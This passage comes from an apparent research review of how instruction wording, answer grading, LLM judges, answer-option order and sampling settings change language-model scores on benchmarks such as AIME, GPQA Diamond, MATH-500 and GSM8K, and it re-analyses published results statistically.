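Rewording the instruction changes accuracy a lot when the benchmark has few questions and when the model gets few of them right. AIME has few questions and low scores, while GSM8K has many questions and high scores.

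| Benchmark | Questions | Average accuracy of the ten models | First term from noise alone | Published average index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 14.5 | 2.2 | 1.83 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.02 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 62.0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 87.9 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

LLaMA 3.2-3B shows this effect within a single model. It solved one, zero, two and three of the 30 AIME questions with the four wordings, giving it an index of 4.23, the highest in the study. On GSM8K, where its gap of 6.6 points is almost certainly real, the formula gives an index of only 0.51, and the published value is 0.40. Gemma 3-12B, with greedy decoding, got one AIME question right with every wording, so its index is zero, the best possible result.

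An index that compares how sensitive benchmarks are to wording would have to subtract the variation expected from noise, and estimating that noise requires at least two runs per wording. Without that correction, the ranking of the four benchmarks is weak evidence of which are more sensitive.

### Do consistent answers mean correct answers?

RCScore also measures how much the text of a model's solutions changes with the instruction. Each problem has four responses, one per wording, which form six pairs. Jang and colleagues score each pair from 0 to 1 in three ways and call the average cross-response similarity.

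The first score compares grammar. A program matches sentences with similar meanings and calculates the share of grammatical patterns they have in common. The second compares vocabulary, using the distinctive words in each response and the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order. The third compares organisation by checking whether matching passages come in the same order, and is lower when their content differs.

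Average similarity between responses ranges from 0.30 to 0.74. Greedy decoding makes the responses more alike. For LLaMA 3.3-70B on GSM8K, it raises similarity to 0.67, from 0.44 with sampling. Larger models also tend to be more consistent. Across the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, similarity correlates with accuracy at 0.66 under sampling and 0.73 under greedy decoding. Jang and colleagues therefore propose consistency as a proxy for a model's accuracy and reliability.

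This correlation could arise even if consistency does not make models more accurate. Part of it comes from mixing easy and hard benchmarks. Solutions to grade-school problems are short and tend to follow the same few steps, so they are similar and usually correct, while contest problems allow many approaches and many mistakes. Calculating the correlation separately for each benchmark removes this effect. With sampling, it is then about 0.7 on MATH-500, 0.6 on AIME and GPQA Diamond, and 0.2 on GSM8K. Ten models are too few to measure these correlations precisely, but differences in difficulty between benchmarks do not seem to explain them fully.

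Much of the rest may come from the model's skill. A model that can solve a problem will tend to reach the same standard solution however the instruction is worded, whereas a weaker model may make a different mistake each time. If so, the responses are similar because they are correct, and forcing a model to be consistent would not improve its accuracy.

When Gemma 3-12B switched from sampling to greedy decoding on MATH-500, its responses became more alike, with similarity rising from 0.46 to 0.63, but its average accuracy fell from 72% to 53%. Neither the smaller nor the larger Gemma model had such a drop, so something may have gone wrong in the 12B runs. Similarity could still be a rough warning sign on questions without an answer key, but accuracy is simpler to measure when there is one.

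### Reasoning models and repeated runs

Reasoning models probably depend less on being told to work step by step, because they are already trained to do so. Several tests of these models use enough runs or questions to detect effects that RCScore could not.

Zhu and colleagues told models to think step by step and put the answer in a box, placing this instruction either before or after the AIME question. They averaged 64 runs for each position. For the four DeepSeek models, the difference was never more than 2.0 points. Across all 20 models, it averaged 1.0 point on AIME 2024 and 0.7 on AIME 2025. Chance would produce an average difference of about 0.8 points between two sets of 64 runs, so position seems to have had almost no effect. Splitting a model across two graphics processors changed scores as much as moving the instruction did.

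Moving the instruction changed scores by at most 3.0 points, for ZR1, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Five of the 20 models moved by 2 points or more on AIME 2024, which is more than chance would normally produce. But the same five moved by only 0.2 to 1.2 points on AIME 2025, and if the instruction's position affected their accuracy, the effect should have shown up on both exams. Zhu and colleagues say that putting the instruction after the question generally works slightly better and that the format of the training data might explain it. Differences this small are weak evidence for either claim.

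Epoch AI varied both the prompt and the temperature for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open reasoning model, on GPQA Diamond. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a gap of about twelve questions, or two standard errors of a single run. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when Epoch AI repeated the test with no changes. This is no evidence that the prompt mattered, but a real effect of two or three points would have been hard to detect. Because the temperature also varied, it could have caused any such effect.

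On MATH-500, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, compared five paraphrased system prompts. Their model was a version of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, which they were training to write out its reasoning before answering. They tested it with greedy decoding at four stages of training:

| Stage | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest prompt | Standard deviation |
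|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.8 | 30.8, 33.2 | 0.8 |
| Step 500 | 38.8 | 36.6, 40.0 | 1.2 |
| Step 1,000 | 38.3 | 36.8, 39.8 | 1.0 |
| End | 40.2 | 39.5, 41.4 | 0.7 |

A single score near 40% on 500 questions has a binomial standard error of 2.2 points. Even if run-to-run noise were only two thirds of that, it alone would make the scores for the five prompts differ by slightly more than they did. The 8.4-point gain from training is much larger than the difference between any two prompts at the same stage, but the changes between step 500 and the end are not. Someone who used a different system prompt at each of those two stages could therefore have reported either progress or decline.

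A prompt effect seen on a small benchmark can disappear on a larger one, as an example from outside mathematics and science shows. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The three prompts were a plain question, a long prompt that assigned the role of an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and a prompt that demanded only the letter of the answer. On a single exam of 77 questions, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% respectively. The 17-point gap was statistically significant (*p* = 0.010), though one such result among eight models is not very surprising. On ten other exams with 1,037 questions in total, the same model scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%.

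Ku also used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin, in this case 2 points. An ordinary significance test cannot show this, because a non-significant result may only mean that the sample was too small. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the equivalence test in all nine comparisons of prompts, while the two small models passed in none. The small models' differences were not significant either, but their scores were too noisy to rule out an effect of 2 points. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 scored about 98% with every prompt, so there were few questions on which a worse prompt could have hurt them. The finding may not carry over to benchmarks that are harder for these models.

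### "Please" and "I order you"

The most detailed results on single questions come from the Wharton School's series on prompting. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They asked each model every GPQA Diamond question 100 times per prompt, at a temperature of zero. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question".

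The choice between these two openings changed GPT-4o's success rate by 63 percentage points on one question and by 61 points in the opposite direction on another. Meincke and colleagues list the ten largest differences in each direction. Together, these twenty differences change the benchmark score by 0.4 points, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel.

They suggest that particular prompts may suit particular questions for unknown reasons. A simpler explanation is that at temperature zero, repeated runs mostly follow the same path, so 100 runs are far from 100 independent attempts. If one opening happens to lead to a path with a mistake in it, most of the 100 runs will contain that mistake. The other opening leads to a different path, which may be better or worse. This would produce large differences on single questions, in both directions, that cancel out over the benchmark, which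 is what happened. Repeating the test at a higher temperature would show whether some wordings really work better for particular questions.

Meincke and colleagues counted how many questions across the whole benchmark each model answered correctly in at least 51, at least 90 or all of the 100 runs. Only one of the six comparisons between the two openings was significant: the share of questions GPT-4o mini answered correctly in at least 51 runs was 6.6 percentage points higher with "Please" than with the order. For GPT-4o, the share was 4.0 points higher with the order, but this difference was not significant. If politeness helped in general, the direction of the difference should not reverse between two models from the same company.

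Removing a line that specified the answer format had a clearer effect, but only by the two stricter standards. GPT-4o answered about 30% of the questions correctly in all 100 runs with the line, and about 22% without it. When a question needed only 90 correct runs to count, removing the line lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 10.1 points and GPT-4o's by 5.6 points, though GPT-4o's drop was not quite statistically significant. The share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in most runs barely changed, at about 47% and 46%, and GPT-4o mini's share didn't change significantly. The format line therefore seems to have made correct answers more consistent without making the models much better at science.

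Other studies of tone reported opposite tendencies. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) reported that rude prompts beat polite ones on ChatGPT-4o, with scores rising from 80.8% for "very polite" to 84.8% for "very rude". The test had 50 base questions, so the difference is two questions. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, and found that neutral or very polite prompts beat very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons. The comparisons overlap, so they provide less evidence than 36 separate tests would. Few of the differences were significant, and none were for Gemini. The largest difference for Llama was 3.2 points, on philosophy questions.

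The difference between wordings is again small when measured with more questions and more runs. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ten runs of GPT-4o on 570 questions for each tone. Accuracy averaged 88.63% with a sycophantic tone and 88.47% with a very polite one, a difference of 0.16 percentage points. Scores for the very polite tone alone ranged from 87.72% to 89.82% across runs, a spread more than ten times as large.

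### When the instruction asks for something else

Some of the large prompt effects in older research come from changing whether the model writes out its working, rather than from sensitivity to phrasing. In *FineMath* (2024), a test of Chinese mathematics problems, GPT-4 scored 73%, 59% and 58% with three prompts. Ending a prompt with "Answer:" seemed to encourage the model to reply at once instead of working through the problem. Skipping the working makes the problem harder because the model can't use each written step in the next one.

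Reasoning models largely avoid this problem because they reason before they begin the visible answer. In Ku's test, the prompt that allowed only a single letter produced about the same accuracy as the others. GPT-5 scored 98.6% with it and 98.8% with the plain question. Switching off the reasoning phase lowered accuracy by up to 8 points.

Adding a lot of advice to the prompt does not seem to help either. Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, tested Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026 on nine sets of science questions. The longest prompts, typically about 2,500 words, were profiles of scientific professions that described a field's methods, tools and common mistakes. Compared with "You are a helpful assistant", a profile that matched the question's subject changed average accuracy by −0.6 points (95% interval −1.5 to +0.2). On SuperGPQA, a separate benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions,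 the change was +0.8 points (−0.6 to +2.1). These intervals exclude a gain of more than about two points on SuperGPQA and almost any gain on average. Kassis also cites a 2025 study by Basil and colleagues in which telling six models to act as experts gave no consistent benefit on GPQA Diamond.

On the first SuperGPQA run, the model answered 54.0% of the questions correctly with the short prompt and 71.6% with the matching profile. The gap arose mostly because the company hosting the model had dropped many of the requests with the short prompt. Long prompts about unrelated professions avoided this problem about as well as the matching profile. After Kassis repeated the failed requests, the gap shrank from 17.6 points to 0.8.

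## Does rewording change the answers or only the grading?

Rewording can change both the answers and the grading. A model may solve the same problems under two wordings but present its answers differently, so that the grading program marks fewer of them correct under one wording. A new wording can also change which problems the model solves, though these changes largely cancel out over a whole benchmark. Grading errors can be far larger than the wording effects described so far. When one public leaderboard replaced its grading program, the scores of some models more than doubled.

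### How a correct answer gets no credit

One problem in the MATH dataset defines an operation # on two numbers. Combining a number with 0 leaves it unchanged, the order of the two numbers does not matter, and increasing the first number by 1 increases the result by the second number plus 1. The task is to find 11 # 5. Since 0 # 5 = 5 and each of the eleven steps from 0 to 11 adds 6, the answer is 71.

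Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes grading errors on the company's ranking of open models. The grading program required every output to end with the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." It extracted nothing from outputs that ended differently, such as "Concluding he has `\boxed{5}` cars", so they got no credit even if the answer was right. An instruction that makes a model use the required sentence more often therefore raises its score without any change in the mathematics.

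A grading program may find a correct answer and still mark it wrong. The leaderboard's program did not treat 1/3 and 0.333333 as equal, and it could not parse intervals, matrices or "100%". Among the four benchmarks, this mainly affects MATH-500, where answers can take many forms.

Models can also lose correct answers by reaching the token limit. Jang and colleagues asked for the solution first and the answer last, so any output that reached their limit of 2,048 tokens contained no answer to grade. A wording that makes a model write more will therefore lower its score on hard problems, even if its reasoning is just as good. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models also write more when they see answer options. They usually solve the question first, and if their result matches no option, they start again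 or check the options one by one.

A short formula shows how grading errors affect a score. Let *a* be the share of answers that are really correct, *m* the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured score is then

$$s = a(1-m) + (1-a)f = f + (1-f-m)\,a$$

Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems under each of two wordings, and the grader never accepts a wrong answer. If the grader marks 2% of the correct answers as wrong under the first wording and 10% under the second, the model scores 78.4% and 72.0%.

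Counting the outputs from which the program extracted no answer would show whether this kind of error caused the largest wording effects on GSM8K. Qwen 2.5-7B's gap of 5.8 points equals 77 questions. If the exclamation produced about 77 more outputs with no extracted answer than the question form did, grading could explain the whole gap.

### Regrading a leaderboard

In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced the old program with Math-Verify, a grader that finds answers in several formats and checks whether two expressions are mathematically equal. It regraded all 3,751 submitted models on 1,324 of the hardest MATH problems. The average model was credited with 61 more correct answers, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. Scores more than doubled for the Qwen models and almost tripled for the DeepSeek models, which usually put their answers in boxes that the old program could not read. The top 20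 in mathematics changed, and some models rose 200 places or more in the overall ranking.

These changes came from differences in how well models copied the format of the worked examples. Rewording did not cause them, since every model's prompt contained the same five examples. Following a format is a useful skill, but a mathematics score should not fall by half because a model lacks it.

Hugging Face said that Math-Verify had completely fixed the problems it listed. Other problems remain, as Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, showed by testing the graders themselves. Xin took 4,990 reference answers, rewrote them in ways that cannot change their value, and counted how many rewrites each grader accepted:

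| Grader | Rewrites accepted |
|---|---|
| Text-matching program from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% |
| Three-step check (exact text, number, algebra) | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default setting for LaTeX | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% |

(LaTeX is the typesetting language in which models usually write formulas. The percentages cover only the kinds of rewriting that each grader is meant to handle.)

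Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of Math-Verify's failures in its default setting. It accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. An instruction that leads a model to finish with a sentence instead of a bare answer could therefore lower its score even when the answer is correct.

Xin generated the rewrites with a program, without regard to how often models write each form, so these percentages do not mean that Math-Verify loses a fifth of all correct answers on a benchmark. In a real solution, for example, the full stop usually comes after the box. Two settings of the same grader disagreed on half of the rewrites, so naming the grader without its settings is not enough.

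The three-step check also accepted some wrong answers because it allowed a relative difference of 0.01%. For example, it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. This cannot happen on AIME, where no answer exceeds 999, but it can on GSM8K, where some answers are large enough.

### Twelve templates, two ways of scoring

If graders cause much of the apparent sensitivity to wording, better grading should reduce it. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flaw or Artifact?* with seven models, six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates per benchmark. They compared automatic scoring to scoring by an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question, the reference answer and the model's output. All models used greedy decoding.

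For each pair of templates, they measured how similarly the models ranked using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table gives the average over all pairs.

| Benchmark | Automatic scoring | LLM judge, same models | LLM judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
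| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | not tested |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

(The first three rows compare four open models in the first two columns. NarrativeQA used one open and three proprietary models. The sixth benchmark, SimpleQA, had no automatic scoring.)

Accuracy also varied less across templates when the judge graded the answers. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under automatic scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, but 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5, so the range was probably 1.7.) Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity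 is largely an artefact of evaluation.

The rise from 0.15 to 0.90 on GPQA overstates the judge's effect, because the second figure includes three stronger proprietary models. Spearman's correlation is calculated from *d*, the number of places that each model moves between two rankings of *K* models:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

If two neighbouring models swap places, the correlation falls to 0.80 with four models but only to 0.96 with seven. If the three proprietary models always took the top three places in the same order, the four open models' correlation of 0.50 would become 0.91 for all seven, slightly more than the published 0.90. Even if the open models were in random order under every template, the correlation for all seven would average 0.82. So only the rise from 0.15 to 0.50 can be attributed to the change in scoring.

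That change also affected how the model answered. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, automatic scoring compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, without letting it write anything. With the judge, the model wrote its answer freely and could reason first. Gemma-2's lowest score on ARC-Challenge was 25%, which is what random guessing would score, so under that template the probabilities reflected almost nothing of what the model knew. The templates may have contributed. One asks for a sentence beginning "I have chosen option", so an option's letter would be an unlikely first word, and four of the twelve number the options instead of lettering them.

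Chandak and colleagues also found that scoring by probability is a poor substitute for a written answer. On MATH problems, scoring the most probable option agreed little better than chance with whether the model could solve the problem (0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Their models had not seen the options, so the set-up was not quite the same as Hua and colleagues'.

The GPQA experiment therefore shows that reading the model's probabilities is less stable than letting it write an answer, but it doesn't measure how much a strict extraction program adds to prompt sensitivity. Measuring that would require grading the same written answers twice, once with the program and once with a judge. The NarrativeQA test did this with an automatic score that counted shared words, so "Fifty years" earned only half credit when the reference was "50 years". The rise from 0.59 to 0.87 in that test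 is good evidence that crude grading can distort a ranking.

On MATH, the rule-based grader already checked mathematical equivalence, and replacing it with a judge made no difference. Among seven models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.96. The prompts also contained worked examples, which probably helped models put their answers where the grader expected them. The wordings varied only mildly, such as "Problem" or "Task" before the question and "Answer" or "Solution" after it, and only eight of the twelve were distinct. But the examples also changed, and the ranking still held.

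Even the GPQA correlation of 0.50 with the judge is weak evidence that wording affects the ranking. The four open models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and probably score close together on such hard questions, so run-to-run noise of two or three points would often change their order.

### Single answers flip, averages hardly move

Hua and colleagues also had three students grade a sample of answers by hand. The sample covered 50 questions from each benchmark, answered under all 12 templates by Gemma-2 for GPQA and by GPT-4.1-mini for MATH. Only 52% of the GPQA questions and 68% of the MATH questions received the same verdict under every template.

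Hua and colleagues cite these figures to support their view that templates have minimal impact. But on 24 of the 50 GPQA questions and 16 of the 50 MATH questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. People graded the answers, so a faulty grading program cannot be the reason.

The figures also sound worse than they are, since one different result out of twelve is enough to spoil the agreement. A better guide is how often two templates disagree. Hua and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa (*κ*), a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, of 0.67 on GPQA and 0.79 on MATH. If *p* is the share of correct answers, the share of questions on which two randomly chosen templates disagree is

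$$D = (1-\kappa)\cdot 2p(1-p)$$

Since 2*p*(1 − *p*) is never more than one half, *D* is at most about 16% on GPQA and 11% on MATH.

If each of these flips is equally likely to raise or lower the score, they mostly cancel. The difference between two templates' scores on *Q* questions then has a standard deviation of √(*D*/*Q*), which is at most 2.9 points on GPQA Diamond and 1.5 points on a test the size of MATH-500. Two runs of the same small DeepSeek model on GPQA Diamond, with the prompt unchanged, typically differ by more than 2.9 points.

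Hua and colleagues ran each template only once, so these flips may just be chance effects that any small change to a prompt can cause. Either way, the claim that wording does not affect benchmark averages is much safer than the claim that it does not affect individual answers.

### How reliable are LLM judges?

Rule-based graders mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three of these graders on answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. The graders rejected about 14% of the correct answers, but more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. They rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are more complicated. Strict grading can therefore make a strong model's lead look smaller than it is.

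Huang and colleagues then had language models judge the answers that Math-Verify had not accepted. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the judge accepted.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 84% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79% | 59% |
| general-verifier (1.5B, trained for grading) | 90% | 86% |

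The untrained judges missed nearly half of the correct answers in this difficult set. Grading with the rules first and using a judge only for rejected answers worked best overall. It recovered about three percentage points of the correct answers, and over 98% of all accepted answers were still correct. The reference verdicts came from GPT-4o, which agreed closely with human graders (a kappa of 0.93).

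Judges can be much worse than this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of grading errors, mostly from research on training. In one, by Cai and colleagues, a rule-based program on MATH-500 rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. An LLM verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. At those rates, a model that solves 30% of the problems would score 27% with the program and 49% with the verifier.

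Such a verifier would also make models look less sensitive to wording, because the formula for the measured score multiplies every real difference by 1 − *f* − *m*, which is 0.50 for this verifier. A real gap of six points between two prompts would appear as three. A smaller spread alone therefore doesn't show that a judge is better. Agreement with human verdicts is the more important test, and Hua and colleagues' judge did well on it, with a kappa of 0.98 on GPQA and 0.86 on MATH.

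A judge that has the reference answer only needs to compare two answers, which is easier than solving the problem. Chandak and colleagues measured agreement with Math-Verify on difficult MATH problems, using a scale similar to kappa. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, scored 0.97 with the reference answer. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it.

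Some judges accept outputs that contain no answer. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which the wrong responses were just a single symbol or a stock opening such as "Thought Process:". On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 81% of them, GPT-4o 15% and OpenAI's o1 6%. A model is unlikely to produce such text on an ordinary benchmark, but a solution cut off at the token limit also lacks a final answer, and a lenient judge might accept it. Evaluators can avoid this by marking outputs without a final answer as wrong before passing the rest to the judge.

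The judge also has a prompt, and its wording can affect the grades. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges the same items under two equivalent instructions, and repeated each instruction to measure the judges' ordinary inconsistency. Rewording reduced agreement by more than that inconsistency on all four tasks, and on two of them the effect met the researchers' threshold for practical importance. The biggest effect was on rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. None of the tasks was mathematical, and checking an answer against a reference leaves less room for interpretation, so the effect is probably smaller on the benchmarks in this report.

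Hua and colleagues' data contain a hint of judge error. When they regraded the ARC-Challenge answers with GPT-4o mini in place of the Gemini judge, the results barely changed for most models, but the standard deviation of Gemini's scores across templates fell from 2.0 points to 0.5. Both judges graded the same answers, so most of the original variation must have come from the Gemini judge, perhaps because it misread many answers under one or two templates.

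### GPQA without its answer options

Grading is hardest when the answer options are removed from a multiple-choice benchmark. Jang and colleagues tested ten models on GPQA Diamond without the options, and the models scored between 1.5% and 8.6%.

Human annotators in Chandak and colleagues' study judged only 126 of the 198 questions to be specific enough to answer without options and to have a single correct answer. The other 72 rely on the options to show what kind of answer is wanted, or have several valid answers. Even a perfect model might therefore be marked wrong on many of them if its valid answers differ from those in the key.

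That cannot explain scores as low as 2%. The best models that Chandak and colleagues tested scored about 60% on the 126 suitable questions, with a language model comparing each answer to the reference. Jang and colleagues' models were mostly smaller, and GPQA is hard, so much of the difference is probably real. The token limit may have removed some answers. Grading could also have lowered the scores, since a program that compares text would reject most correct answers worded differently from the key.

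Scores this close to zero can show very little about wording, so an effect that would be serious on the ordinary version of GPQA could easily go unnoticed here. For example, an instruction that lowers a score from 50% to 40% reduces the odds of a correct answer by a third. The same reduction would take a model from 4.5%, the average in this test, to 3.0%, a loss of three questions out of 198. That drop is no larger than the standard error of a single run at 4.5%, which is 1.5 points.

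## Which other test settings move the score?

Several settings that evaluators seldom mention affect scores much more than the instruction's wording does. Putting the correct option first in every GPQA question adds several points. One model scored from 0% to 69% on MATH-500 depending on its template, and another answered four fewer of the 30 AIME questions correctly because its hosting service was badly configured. However, splitting a model across two graphics cards changes the score no more than rerunning the test does.

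### The position of the correct answer

The GPQA Diamond dataset always stores the correct answer ahead of the three wrong ones, as *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) points out. Evaluation software should rearrange the options, but some programs keep the stored order, which makes A the correct answer every time. Zhu and colleagues used this arrangement as their control layout and compared it with three others on 20 reasoning models:

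| Layout | Letters from top to bottom | Place of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A, B, C, D | always first, at A |
| Permuted letters | B, A, C, D (or C, A, B, D, or D, A, B, C) | always first, at B (or C, or D) |
| Moved answer | A, B, C, D | always at B (or C, or D) |
| Randomised | A, B, C, D | at a random letter |

Moving the correct answer away from A changed scores by about 6 points on average and by 12.4 at most. Permuting the letters changed them by 9.8 points on average and 16.0 at most. The paper gives one figure per model for each kind of change, apparently the largest difference from the control. Thirty-one of these 40 figures exceed 5 points. Two 64-run averages on GPQA Diamond typically differ by less than half a point by chance, so the effect is real.

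Permuting the letters had the larger effect, which is odd because the correct answer stayed on the first line. Models may favour the letter A. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites earlier research in which a preference for certain letters outweighed the preference for certain positions. A model may also default to calling the first option "A" when its label is B. Evaluators have no reason to permute the letters this way, so the 6-point figure matters more in practice.

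*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes how Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered an easier science question about which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat, light, solar and electrical, arranged in four different orders. The model chose A every time, so it was right only when "heat" was option A. In the other three orders, "heat" still received between 32% and 44% of the probability, so the model's bias toward A outweighed its partial knowledge of the answer.

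A simple calculation shows how this affects a score. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, choosing A with probability *g*. If the correct answer is always at A, its score is

$$s_A = k + (1-k)\,g$$

With *k* at 40% and *g* at 35%, the model scores 61% when the correct answer is always A. If it divides its other guesses equally among B, C and D, it scores 53% when the correct answer is always one of those letters. Under random placement it scores 55%, because each guess has a one in four chance of being right whatever the model's favourite letter is.

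Randomising the answer order therefore removes the advantage a model gets from preferring a particular letter, although the model still has that preference. A single shuffle of 198 questions won't put exactly a quarter of the correct answers at each letter, but in this example the imbalance typically changes the score by only a quarter of a point. Evaluators who already make several runs can do slightly better by moving each correct answer through all four positions.

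The formula also implies that weaker models gain more from a favourable layout, because they guess more often. In Zhu and colleagues' results, moving the correct answer changed scores by an average of 8.3 points for the ten models with 1.5 billion parameters and 4.0 points for the ten larger ones. Always putting the correct answer at A therefore makes weak models look closer to strong ones than they are.

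The position of the correct answer can also change how equally good models rank. *SCOPE* (2025) found that the ChatGPT and Llama models it tested chose the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the last. Always putting the correct answer first would therefore raise the ChatGPT and Llama models' scores and lower the other two models' scores.

Zhu and colleagues found that most models scored lower when the answer options were shuffled, and suggest that shuffling makes a model's choices less stable. It seems more likely that the control scores were too high. They exceed DeepSeek's own GPQA results for the same four models by 6.5, 5.6, 2.2 and 5.3 points, whereas on AIME 2024 the average difference is almost zero. This pattern would make sense if DeepSeek shuffled the options in its own GPQA tests.

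The stored order can also mislead researchers who study people. Participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity* saw the options in this order and chose the first one 38.2% of the time, compared with 20.9% on other tests, where the order was random. The first option was always correct in the stored order, so 38.2% is also the participants' accuracy, and people with no position bias could reach it by knowing some of the answers. The paper instead treats the higher rate as a sign of position bias.

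### Different copies of the same AIME

Some AIME problems come with a diagram, which a text-only language model can't process, so some copies of the exam include the diagram as code and others leave it out. Zhu and colleagues compared three copies of AIME 2024 and three of AIME 2025.

One 2024 problem describes eight circles, each touching the next, inside a triangle. The text does not say that the circles rest on one side of the triangle, but the diagram code shows this by placing all eight centres one radius above that side. In a 2025 problem about colouring the edges of a small grid, the diagram only illustrates one allowed colouring, and the text is complete without it.

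Using a different copy of the benchmark changed scores by an average of 1.4 points on AIME 2024 and 1.9 on AIME 2025. Each number is apparently the larger of two differences from the control copy, and chance alone would make that larger difference about 1.1 points. The AIME 2024 effect is therefore hard to distinguish from noise, while the AIME 2025 effect is probably real but small. Models usually did better when the figure code was complete.

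The largest shift, 3.9 points for the 32B DeepSeek model on AIME 2025, may be overstated because the model's control average was 2.7 points higher than its average in the later series of runs. If the control average was too high by that much, the choice of copy accounts for only about one point. Shifts of 3.8 and 3.3 points for two other models are better evidence, since the 3.3-point shift is for the 14B DeepSeek model, whose control average barely changed in the later series.

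### Graphics cards, sampling settings and software

Evaluators split a large model across several graphics cards, a technique called tensor parallelism, when it does not fit on one card or when they want to leave memory free for longer answers. When Zhu and colleagues tested this with two cards, scores moved about as much as they would by chance, by less than 2 points except for one change of 2.2 points. Evaluators should still record the number of cards so that others can reproduce the set-up, but splitting the model cannot explain a large difference between two published scores.

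The extra memory can affect scores more than the split. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lowering the output length limit reduced accuracy, especially on problems that need long solutions.

They also varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and a single model's average accuracy changed by up to 15 points. When they varied top-p over the same range, it changed by up to 8. Each AIME average came from ten seeds, so a model's highest and lowest averages across eleven settings would differ by about 6 points by chance alone. Among nine models, the largest such difference would be about 8 points. The top-p result is therefore no larger than chance would produce, while the temperature result probably includes a real effect. Part of it may still be noise, because averaging ten runs does little to reduce noise at a temperature of zero.

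Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend using the best temperature for each model, because a setting that suits one model may handicap another. But an evaluator who tries eleven temperatures on AIME and keeps the best score can expect to gain about 3 points by luck. It is safer to choose the temperature using other questions, or to use the developer's recommendation.

Changing the evaluation software had little visible effect. The 1.5B DeepSeek model scored 26.6% on AIME 2024 with both lighteval and evalchemy, two widely used libraries. Another model, s1.1-7B, scored 22.2% and 17.7%, but these are averages of only three seeds, so the gap could be chance.

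### Models that only continue text

Templates have the largest effect on base models, which are trained only to continue text and not yet to follow instructions. A base model given a bare mathematics question may write a solution, or it may write another question, since textbook exercises often follow one another. A template that looks like a conversation makes an answer the more likely continuation.

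Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, compared three prompt formats on several base models. Their R1 template describes a conversation in which an assistant reasons between one pair of tags and answers between another. The Qwen-Math template uses the chat markers of Alibaba's Qwen models and includes an instruction to reason step by step and box the answer. The third format was the question alone.

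Llama and DeepSeek base models answered questions more often with a suitable template, as one would expect. The Qwen 2.5 models did the opposite and always answered when they received the bare question. The two Qwen 2.5-Math models also scored best that way:

| Prompt | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 7B, MATH-500 | 7B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 61.8 | 69.0 | 20.0 |
| Four worked examples | 50.4 | 61.6 | 3.3 |
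| Qwen-Math template | 33.0 | 50.6 | 16.7 |
| R1 template | 21.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

(All scores come from greedy decoding with at most 3,000 tokens. The paper prints 0.2 for the 7B model's AIME score without a template, but the average in the same row fits 20.0.)

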